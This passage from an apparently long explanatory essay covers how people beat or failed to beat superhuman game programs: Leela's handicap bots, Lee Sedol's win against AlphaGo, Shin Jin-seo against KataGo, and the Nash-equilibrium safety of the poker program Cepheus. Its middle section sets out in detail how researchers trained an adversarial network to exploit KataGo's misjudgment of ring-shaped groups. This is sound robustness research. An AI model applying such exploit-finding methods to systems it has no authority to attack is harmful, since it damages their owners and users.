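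These handicap bots, however, avoid exchanges and set problems for the opponent, even if that means making objectively worse moves. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that creating tension matters much more in these games than finding the best move. A weakness in a handicap bot might therefore not exist in the standard engine.

The 2026 challenge offers some evidence on whether practice helps. Kaufman promised $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Xiong succeeded. He had a losing record on his first day but finished 20–14 overall, and he said that many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped. However,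 if there were no draws, a player evenly matched with the bot would do at least that well about one time in five. The bot's results were more than 100 points worse at the slower speed, but most of those games came after the players had practiced at the faster one, so it's hard to separate the effect of experience from that of extra time.

Other players practiced a great deal with little success. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Blass (2025) counted 177 consecutive knight-odds games played by the international master Mario Villanueva, who had beaten the bot before. He lost 169 of them and won two.

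Some people have found counter-strategies. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how one player exploited the bot's habit of following normal opening theory even when it is missing a knight, which is risky in sharp positions. After several failed attempts, he won with an eighteenth-century gambit and a rook sacrifice. Players can also still get draws by closing the position. In the discussion started by *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), the amateur Pablo Ignacio Restrepo posted three draws against the rook-odds bot. He locked the pawns and then, in two of the games, moved his king back and forth for dozens of moves. However, he had started a rook ahead, and the bot generally accepts repetition when it is still far behind.

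By December 2025 the handicap bots had played more than a million games. None of the methods people reported using against them resembles the attack on KataGo, which works even when the human starts far behind. This is fairly strong evidence that there is no simple winning trick that human players could find by chance. It is weaker evidence that a computer couldn't find one, since KataGo's weakness went unnoticed until a program found it.

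## AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol and what followed

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to defeat one of the world's best Go players. In March 2016 it won four of its five games against Lee Sedol of South Korea. Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo's networks misevaluated a position and its search did not reveal the mistake until several moves later.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks, and DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players. AlphaGo's Monte Carlo tree search kept three numbers for every move *a* in a position *s*. P(s, a) is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and Q(s, a) is the average result of those simulations for the player making the move.

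Each simulation has four steps. The first is selection. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position and c is a constant. The second part of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the policy network considers likely and the search has seldom tried.

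When the simulation leaves the part of the tree already built, the program adds the new position and gets move probabilities for it from the policy network, a step called expansion. To evaluate the position, the 2016 version averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end by a simpler policy. Later programs such as AlphaGo Zero dropped the quick games. In the last step, backup, the program adds the result to the averages for all the moves that led there, counting a 20% chance for White as 80% for Black. Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo then plays the move it has tried most often.

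In this invented position, White is to move, the search has run 100 simulations, and c = 1. Results range from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 59 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.3999 | 41 | 0.280 | 0.095 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.292 | 0.001 | 0.293 |

The program hasn't tried C yet, so suppose it assigns C the average result of the simulations so far. The next simulation follows A. If that simulation ends in a position worth 0.20 to White, A's average drops from 0.300 to 0.298. A's total is still the highest, so the next simulation follows A again.

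If the averages for A and B stay about the same, the program first tries C after roughly 10,000 simulations, and then evaluates it only once. If the value network scores the resulting position too low, the search will rarely return to it. The search can therefore miss a strong move when the policy network gives it a low probability and the value network also scores what follows incorrectly.

### Move 78

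To prepare for the match, Lee could study only five official AlphaGo games, all wins against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and the program had improved since then. He lost the first three games and therefore the match.

In game four, on 13 March, Lee played White. He took secure territory in the corners and along the sides, while AlphaGo built a large framework of black stones in the center. Lee deliberately staked the game on one complicated fight, because he would lose unless he broke into the framework before it became territory. By move 77 AlphaGo was ahead, and most commentators thought Lee was losing.

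Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two black stones in the center. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was the mistake, but that the value network still gave AlphaGo around a 70% chance of winning then. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

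AlphaGo then played a string of moves that made its position worse, as Monte Carlo programs were known to do. These programs maximize the chance of winning rather than the score, so once every sound move seems to lose, they may select a move that works only if the opponent misses an obvious reply. Strong players don't miss it, so the program usually loses more points. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

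The eight-move delay resembles the horizon effect in chess, but AlphaGo's value network was apparently wrong about a family of related positions, so searching a few moves deeper might not have helped.

### Was it a counter-strategy?

Lee adapted during the match. After the second game, he stayed up most of the night studying AlphaGo's play with other professionals. After winning the fourth, he said that the program seemed weaker as Black and handled unexpected moves badly. He had won that game as White, but he asked to play Black in game five because he thought a win as Black would be worth more.

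In game five Lee again took territory early and let AlphaGo have the center. AlphaGo made another serious mistake in a corner, where Hassabis said it missed a standard tactical sequence. Human players learn this sequence as a pattern, but working it out without the pattern requires reading many moves ahead. Lee took the lead, but AlphaGo gradually caught up, and he resigned after 280 moves.

Lee won one of the two games in which he used this plan, which is too few to tell whether it was a reliable counter-strategy. It was also a normal strategy that had worked against people for centuries, so it doesn't look much like a trick aimed at one program. The wedge probably shouldn't have worked, because later analysis found replies that would have kept AlphaGo ahead. Lee said in 2019 that he had won because of a bug in AlphaGo's response to a tricky move.

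DeepMind's researchers treated the loss in game four as part of a wider problem. They used the word "delusions" for positions that AlphaGo misjudged for many moves in a row, and worked to remove them from later versions. David Silver, who led the project, said that the most successful remedy was to rely more on self-play and less on human knowledge. So the hard position in game four probably exposed a more general weakness. Lee found one example of that weakness, but not a way to produce it at will. Nobody else had the chance to look for one, because DeepMind never released the program.

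### The record after 2016

Professionals could still beat weaker programs for about a year after AlphaGo's victory. They won several even games against DeepZenGo, a Japanese program that also combined neural networks with search.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | DeepZenGo | Cho Chikun | even | Cho won 2–1 |
| Dec. 2016–Jan. 2017 | AlphaGo Master | leading professionals online | even, fast games | program won 60–0 |
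| March 2017 | DeepZenGo | Mi Yuting, Park Junghwan, Iyama Yuta | even | program won one of three |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | even, 3 hours each | program won 3–0 |
| December 2019 | HanDol | Lee Sedol | two stones, even, two stones | Lee won the first game and lost the others |

AlphaGo Master, a much stronger version that DeepMind entered anonymously on two Go servers, won all 60 of its games against professionals. If the professionals had had a 5% chance of winning each game, they would have lost all 60 less than 5% of the time. The streak is strong evidence that Master was dominant on average, but it tells us little about how Master would do against players who had adapted to it, since most games allowed less than a minute per move and the whole run lasted about a week.

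Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, did no better against AlphaGo in May 2017, despite having more time to think. He lost the first game by only half a point, but it was less close than that sounds. AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, so when it was ahead it would give up points to make the win safer. The final margin between a program like this and a human is therefore a very poor measure of the difference in strength.

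DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after that match. Later in 2017 it described AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11. DeepMind's ratings put that version 327 Elo points above Master, which implies an expected score of 87%, so the ratings closely predicted the result. But both programs came from the same line of development, so the match was unlikely to expose any weakness they shared. DeepMind had also estimated that Master could give the 2016 version three handicap stones, but warned that this estimate came from games between programs and might not apply to human opponents.

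In January 2019 Shin Jin-seo, then 18, became the fifth South Korean professional to lose to the South Korean program HanDol, according to Aju News, and said that his generation would struggle to win even if they worked hard. Lee retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. In his farewell match against HanDol the next month, he won the first game with a two-stone handicap after the program made an elementary mistake. He lost the second game on even terms and the third with two stones again.

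By then most professionals were trying to learn from the programs rather than beat them. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) writes that students can now learn far more because they can study games played by AI. Shin is the best example of a professional learning from the programs. A 2022 study found that he chose KataGo's preferred move 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals (Live in the Future, *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*).

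### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul, each with a two-stone handicap. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move throughout. Shin told the *Busan Ilbo* that he had chosen the handicap himself because he doubted that even two-stone games would be easy.

| Game | Date | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
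| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4½ points | 290 or 299 moves (reports differ) |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11½ points | 221 moves |

Shin lost the first game badly enough to suggest that two handicap stones were too few. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that he counterattacked early, KataGo punished the counterattack, and he resigned. He said afterwards that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses.

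Shin changed his approach for the second game. He chose a long, complicated opening sequence that settles a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报. KataGo still fought back in the middle of the game, and for a while Shin thought he was losing. In the third game he again avoided fights. He made his one big attack at move 80, turned the top and center into territory, and then counted and recounted the score until the end, 观察者网 reports.

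Shin did adapt, and within only a few days. But keeping things simple is wise for anyone with a head start against a stronger player, and in an even game he would have no lead to protect. Shin did identify one habit that might be specific to KataGo. He said that when it is behind, it doesn't try unlikely moves that could turn the game around. A human giving a handicap would normally set traps and hope for mistakes. If KataGo doesn't, handicap games make it look somewhat weaker than it is, as they would a chess engine that lacked the special training given to Leela's handicap bots.

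### What two stones are worth

In an even game, Black moves first and White gets 6½ or 7½ points in compensation. Moving first is therefore worth about 6 or 7 points. An extra move is worth about twice that, because it takes the first-move advantage from one player and gives it to the other.

With two handicap stones, Black starts with two stones on the board and White moves next. As Lantz explains in *go lives*, this gives Black one more move than in an even game. White also loses the compensation, so Black leads by about k + 2k = 3k, or 18 to 21 points. The same reasoning gives a lead of (2n − 1)k for n stones, but it becomes less reliable as n grows because later stones do not all add the same amount.

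Reports of the match put the lead slightly lower, at 17 to 18½ points. Lantz calls this only a slight advantage, while Live in the Future compares it to a rook in chess. The second description is more accurate for equal players at this level, whose games are often decided by a few points. At the start of game three, a computer estimate gave Shin a 99% chance of winning. The estimate is based on both sides playing about as well as the program, so KataGo's victory from a similar position in game one shows how many points Shin could lose to it over a full game.

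The handicap measures strength by finding the point where games become even. Live in the Future seeks a more precise estimate by subtracting Shin's winning margins from an 18-point head start. That gives KataGo an advantage of more than 18 points in game one, 13½ in game two and about 7 in game three, and the article concludes that the gap depends on the human's style of play. But Shin had no reason to maximize his margin, and players who are safely ahead often give up points to avoid risk. His improvement could also come from practice or luck. If he had only a 30% chance of winning each game, he would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time.

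Two stones is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap between KataGo and the best human player under these time limits, but three games can't rule out a larger gap. The newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* pointed out that KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals when giving them two stones, so Shin is probably unusually strong at this handicap. More thinking time for KataGo might also have widened the gap.

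Handicap stones measure the difference in skill only when both players win by ordinary means. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo after giving it nine stones. By the formula above, that would put him more than 100 points ahead of KataGo, which is about 18 points ahead of Shin. But Shin would beat Pelrine easily, so the nine stones measured how much damage KataGo's flaw could do rather than how well Pelrine plays Go.

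Many headlines left out the handicap, including 강's *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* (2026), 이데일리's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) and PC Gamer's. In a forum discussion where CobraCommander quoted a line about the two-stone handicap, another reader admitted having assumed from the headline that the games were even. Shin himself told the *Busan Ilbo* that he didn't think he had beaten AI, and that a human playing at their best can barely hold out in even games.

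Shin left convinced that the gap can shrink, and 이데일리 quotes him as wanting to try again on less favorable terms. The sponsor plans another match next year. The natural next step would be a one-stone handicap, in which Black moves first and White gets no compensation. Shin would then start about 6 or 7 points ahead, which is less than he would have needed to win game two.

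## How a simple strategy beat superhuman Go programs

The strategy that Kellin Pelrine used against KataGo came from a small neural network that Wang and colleagues trained only to beat KataGo. They used less than a seventh of the computation that went into training KataGo, and the network never became good at Go.

### Training against a frozen opponent

The program under attack, called the victim, was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time. Its parameters stayed fixed throughout. The researchers allowed themselves "gray-box" access, meaning they could run the network on any position and read its output, but couldn't look at its parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access.

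Ordinary self-play would have produced another strong Go player, so Wang and colleagues changed it in two ways. The attacking program, or adversary, trained by playing against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from both sides would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched, it also used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies. A normal search assumes that the opponent will answer well, but this one could find bad moves that work because KataGo answers them badly.

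The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost almost every game to full-strength KataGo, so it first played an early version of the program. KataGo's developer has published its whole training history, and the adversary moved on to a later version whenever it was winning more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest version playing without search, it faced the same network with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

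KataGo's training took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single V100 graphics chip and about 57 million games. The final adversary trained on about a million games and used 14% as much computation, which is still 2,223 days, or about six years, on one chip. Its network was also far smaller, needing about a fiftieth of the computation per position.

### An early attack that relied on passing

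The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the rules used in these games, each player scores their stones plus any empty area that touches only their stones. An area that touches both colors counts for neither player. The adversary took one corner and scattered hopeless stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and most of KataGo's territory didn't count because the scattered stones touched it.

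This adversary used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 134 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

KataGo really did lose under these rules, which it had trained on. Some people suspected that it had merely followed the human custom of agreeing to remove hopeless stones before counting, but Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it do so.

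This weakness was easy to fix, though. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of its games to the standard version of the attack, and with 32 visits it stopped losing. A hard-coded rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely. The researchers then repeated the training process against the patched program, and the second adversary found a much more serious weakness.

### The ring

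In Go, stones of one color that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are safe and which need another move.

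The second adversary uses what Wang and colleagues call the cyclic attack. It starts by placing a small group in an area that KataGo is likely to control. KataGo surrounds the group, which is usually sensible, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. Meanwhile, the adversary builds a loose second ring around the first, trapping KataGo's stones between the group inside and the stones outside. The adversary then fills the trapped stones' liberties one by one while KataGo plays elsewhere. When the last one is filled, KataGo loses the entire ring and the game.

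In one game that the team's Go expert analyzed, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10 because the adversary's opening was poor. The adversary began its inner group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo played another 109 moves in a lost position.

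For most of a game against this strategy, KataGo typically gives itself a winning chance of over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, long after the last chance to escape. AlphaGo faced a much harder problem against Lee Sedol, but its misjudgment lasted only about eight moves after the losing reply.

The attack usually ends in a lopsided win for one side or the other. In the sample games in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary mostly wins by more than 100 points, but when it fails it loses by up to 282, because it gives away most of the board to set up the ring. KataGo may not have recognized the danger even in some of the games it won. In four of the ten adversary losses that the expert examined, the adversary could have captured the ring but didn't. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that any player would make to finish a won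 game.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that attacks that beat the newest KataGo worked poorly against an early, much weaker version. Some people had assumed that such weaknesses would disappear as systems became more capable. The team's expert suspects that the weak version played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group. A stronger program skips such moves because they normally waste a turn.

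### How much protection search gave

The adversary had trained against the patched KataGo, but it also beat the original program, which didn't have the rule against early passing. These are its results against the original.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

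The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more didn't help. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

More search did help KataGo, but much less than it helps in normal games. Increasing its search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, raised its score from 2.7% to 28%, a gain of about 460 Elo points. Wang and colleagues estimate that in ordinary games between Go programs, a 50-fold increase, from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, is worth about 830 points. KataGo played only 50 games at the highest setting, so its true score could plausibly be from 16% to 42%, but even 42% would mean a gain of less than 600 points. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of search, because KataGo ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish these games in a reasonable time, which makes each visit less effective.

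The adversary's win rate could also have fallen because KataGo built fewer rings when it searched more, or because the adversary, which always modeled KataGo as playing without search, predicted its moves less well. To check whether KataGo's judgment improved, the researchers returned to the last position it could still have won in each of ten games it had lost at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten, so search can correct the error.

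However, those games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against opponents using up to 256 visits. The final adversary set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's fatal mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits for one move in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

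This resembles the horizon effect in chess. KataGo's network scores the ring as safe wherever a line of play stops short of the capture, so its search finds the danger only in lines that reach the capture. Each extra move of delay multiplies the number of lines to examine, and the adversary can add delay more easily than KataGo can add search. KataGo remained vulnerable at these settings, although a small fraction of that search should have been enough if search alone protected a program from counter-strategies.

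### From the adversary to human players

Wang and colleagues tried the same adversary, without further training, on two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These win rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and even top professionals almost never beat either program. It won those games with the ring too, according to a team member's comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay about the attack.

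The ring adversary can't have won by being good at Go. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice player, beat it by 36½ and 65½ points, and beat the earlier passing adversary by more than 250. On a public Go server, the ring adversary played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It still used KataGo as its model of the opponent in these games, so it might have done somewhat better if it could have predicted human moves.

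Pelrine learned the method by studying the adversary's game records, then played without computer assistance. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. In the one game he lost to the server bot, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. *Human games* also records that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

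That is a far better score than the adversary's 6.1%, although the adversary faced Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits. Pelrine probably did better because he understood the idea and could adjust it to a new opponent, while the adversary still chose moves by predicting how KataGo would reply. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

An adversary program found this strategy after about a million games, and a human then learned it. Programmers already knew of other weak spots in Go programs, such as long capturing sequences called ladders and one notoriously complicated opening, and KataGo's developer had dealt with those by hand. Ring-shaped groups hardly ever came up, and nobody knew that an opponent could produce them in game after game. A player doesn't have to be a professional to use the strategy, but has to be strong enough to maintain the encirclement.

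### Why KataGo misjudges rings

One proposed cause is that the network miscounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighboring points on the board. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the network learned to pass running totals of liberties from stone to stone. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring with six liberties, however, the totals can go around more than once and count the same six again, so the network treats the group as having twelve or eighteen. The group then looks too safe to need defending, even though it is only six enemy moves from capture.

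There is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error. Wu found that KataGo usually judges the position correctly if someone edits it to break the ring, even when the inner group remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, just enough to close or break a ring without changing the best move or which groups were safe. A few channels in the network's 26th layer reacted strongly to the difference, but not in a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions. These tests show that KataGo responds to the ring itself, but they don't show that it counts liberties twice. Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general explanation, which also relies on the rarity of rings.

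The flaw doesn't require a convolutional network. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a Go program built on a vision transformer, a network in which distant points can exchange information directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained version of the ring adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. A transformer could still learn a faulty way to count liberties, but the structure of KataGo's network doesn't force the error.

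The other proposed cause is that self-play rarely produces large rings whose safety is in doubt. Wu estimates that they occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A counting method that fails only on rings is therefore right almost all the time, so training does little to replace it with a more complicated one. Self-play may also make such gaps permanent, because both sides share the same misjudgment. Neither tries to attack a ring, so leaving one undefended goes unpunished.

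Wu made this estimate only after the defeats, but a later change to the training data supports it. The developers set a few tenths of a percent of self-play games to start from positions with rings, and within two months KataGo's judgment of many such positions changed dramatically. Such a small addition would hardly have mattered if rings had already been common. New ring attacks still beat KataGo later.

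The two explanations fit together, and neither seems sufficient alone. Large rings are also rare in human games. Wu says a notable one appears in top professional play only once every few years. Yet people who have never seen one can work out that it is in danger by counting its empty points, the same rule they apply to every group. KataGo seems to have learned a substitute for that rule that is accurate on the positions it normally encounters. Gaps in coverage are dangerous when a program generalizes this way, and its record in ordinary games doesn't reveal where this happens.

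No experiment has isolated self-play as the cause. Every program known to be vulnerable learned by a method like AlphaZero's, and the transformer program did too. A Go program of similar strength trained against a wide variety of opponents would be a better test.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

The researchers described KataGo in stronger terms as their attack improved. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of the work by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, called KataGo's search setting "near-superhuman". The version published in 2023, which includes the ring attack and the games at 10 million visits, calls the program superhuman without qualification.

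The 2023 essay's title states the opposite conclusion. Its argument is that if strong amateurs can reliably beat the best Go programs, those programs probably aren't superhuman. The essay originally said that Go was no longer "solved", but readers objected that a game is solved only when its perfect play is known, which was never true of Go.

A more substantial objection was that the credit belongs to the algorithm that found the exploit, using a large amount of computation. The essay's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won when a player remembers a good line. This seems right for Pelrine's games, because he had to apply a general idea to positions he hadn't seen before, against a program that could respond with any legal move. How he learned the idea doesn't change who won, though it does matter for judging how easily people could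 have found it.

The reader who raised this objection also suspected that only KataGo had the flaw, but withdrew that point after the researchers listed other programs that shared it.

The evidence that these programs are superhuman comes from ordinary games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo overtakes the best human at around 128 visits per move and is more than 600 Elo points ahead at 512. They chain together results from several programs and assume that ratings are transitive, an assumption that fails badly for their own adversary. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. ELF OpenGo, which KataGo surpassed years ago, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. In an interview published by Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that FineArt wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals even when it gives them a two-stone handicap.

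FineArt is also one of the programs that people have beaten with rings. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, one of the leaders of the research, said his team had started to say "typically superhuman". Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Wu's wording is more useful because it separates average dominance, which KataGo has, from dominance over opponents who have adapted to it, which KataGo lacked even when it could examine 10 million positions before each move.

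## What a Nash equilibrium guarantees

KataGo's developers had no way to calculate how badly it could lose to an opponent who studied it. Researchers have done that calculation for Cepheus, a program that plays one form of poker. A perfect opponent would win about one standard opening bet from it every thousand hands. Cepheus loses so little because it plays very close to a Nash equilibrium. This protection depends on several conditions that similar-looking programs often fail to meet.

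### Equilibrium and exploitability

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses y. Either strategy may mix actions at random. In a zero-sum game the second player receives −u(x, y). A pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every x and y,

u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y)

The left half means that the first player gains nothing by leaving x\*, and the right half means that the second player gains nothing by leaving y\*. Because the second player's gains are the first player's losses, the right half also guarantees that no opponent can push the payoff of x\* below u(x\*, y\*).

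John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that such a safe level always exists in a finite game of this kind:

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

On the left, the first player announces a strategy and the second picks the best reply. On the right, the second player announces first. In rock-paper-scissors without random mixing, whoever announces a move loses, so the left side would be −1 and the right side +1. Once players can mix, announcing "a third of each" gives the opponent nothing to exploit, and both sides equal 0. The number v is the value of the game.

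Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this level against its best response:

exploitability of x = v − min_y u(x, y)

Suppose somebody plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

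Always playing paper gains 0.1 per game. No mixture of moves does better, because a mixture's result is an average of these three rows. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.1.

Many games favor one seat. If the dealer in two-player poker has an advantage of d, an equilibrium strategy earns at least d on average as dealer and at least −d in the other seat, so it can't lose on average over equal numbers of hands in each seat.

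The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the complete strategy, because the minimum over y already covers a perfect reply. Changing tactics from hand to hand doesn't help the opponent either, since the guarantee applies to each hand separately. The equilibrium player has to hide only their cards and the outcome of each random choice.

### Finding an equilibrium through regret

Poker programs usually approach an equilibrium by counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in the 2007 paper *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR is easiest to understand by starting with a game that has a single decision.

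After T rounds, a player's regret for an action a is the amount by which always playing a would have beaten the player's actual results:

R(a) = Σ [u(a, y_t) − u(x_t, y_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Regret matching then sets the probability of each action in proportion to its regret and gives actions with negative regret zero probability. If a program plays rock and loses to paper, it scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so its regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If it plays scissors and loses to rock, the regret for rock rises by 1 and the regret for paper by 2. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

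The current strategy can keep chasing the opponent's last few moves like this for a long time. The average over all rounds is what settles down. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies and g the first player's average payoff, and suppose neither player's regret, divided by T, exceeds ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than g + ε against ȳ, and none would have held x̄ below g − ε:

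max_x u(x, ȳ) ≤ g + ε and min_y u(x̄, y) ≥ g − ε

Suppose that both players' average regret is at most ε. By the minimax theorem, the first player can always get at least the game's value v against the second player's average strategy ȳ, so the first player's average payoff g is at least v − ε. The first player's average strategy x̄ therefore never earns less than v − 2ε, and the exploitability of the average strategy is at most 2ε.

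Poker has far too many complete strategies for a program to track the regret of each. Even Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has more than 10^86 strategies that involve no randomness. CFR instead tracks regret at each information set, which consists of all the positions where the player sees the same cards of their own, the same public cards and the same betting so far. The program has to act the same way in all of these positions because it can't tell them apart.

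At each information set, CFR weights the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead there if the program tried to get there itself. That is the "counterfactual" part. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this keeps the program learning even in situations that its own strategy now rarely reaches. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at all the information sets, so a program can reduce each one independently. With regret matching at every set,

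average regret ≤ Δ · I · √A / √T

where Δ is the range of payoffs, I is the player's number of information sets and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

AlphaZero and KataGo also learn from self-play, but they keep their latest network instead of an average, and nobody has a comparable bound for them.

### Cepheus and the lifetime of poker

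Cepheus plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported that they had essentially solved the game. It has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 after combining those that differ only by symmetry. Storing the regrets and the strategy uncompressed would have taken 262 terabytes, so they compressed the data and spread it over the disks of 200 computers.

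The program used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero. An action that did badly early on can then come back into use as soon as it proves useful, because later gains don't first have to offset a large negative total. The program ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days.

The general bound is too loose to be useful at this scale, since after 1,579 iterations it would still allow losses of more than a trillion big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and the usual unit of stakes). Bowling and colleagues therefore computed a best response to the final strategy and found that it won 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They had also computed the average strategy, but discarded it because it was more exploitable. The evidence that Cepheus is safe thus comes from this measurement, because the theorem about averages doesn't directly cover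 the final strategy. The same calculation put the dealer's advantage between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about 90 times the remaining error.

How long would a perfect opponent need to show an edge? The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 thousandths. After n hands, the opponent's average winnings have a standard error of 5,000/√n. For an edge of 0.986 to stand 1.64 standard errors above zero, the usual one-sided 95% test,

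n = (1.64 × 5,000 / 0.986)² ≈ 69 million hands

Bowling and colleagues imagined somebody who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to 61 million hands, but even an even chance of a result that clear would take 69 million. A 95% chance would take four times as many, or 316 years at the same pace, and the player would have to play the best response throughout without a mistake.

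### Where the guarantee runs out

An equilibrium strategy can still lose any particular session, so a few human wins don't show whether anyone has found a counter-strategy. The top fifth of regular visitors to the Cepheus website lost 0.087 big blinds per hand. Over 1,000 hands against such a player, Cepheus would win 87 big blinds on average, with a standard deviation of 158, so it would finish behind in about 29% of sessions.

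The game must also be zero-sum in what the players actually win and lose. When a casino takes a fee from each pot, two equally skilled players both lose money on average. More generally, if an opponent can hurt a player without gaining from it, the player can lose even when the opponent can't gain.

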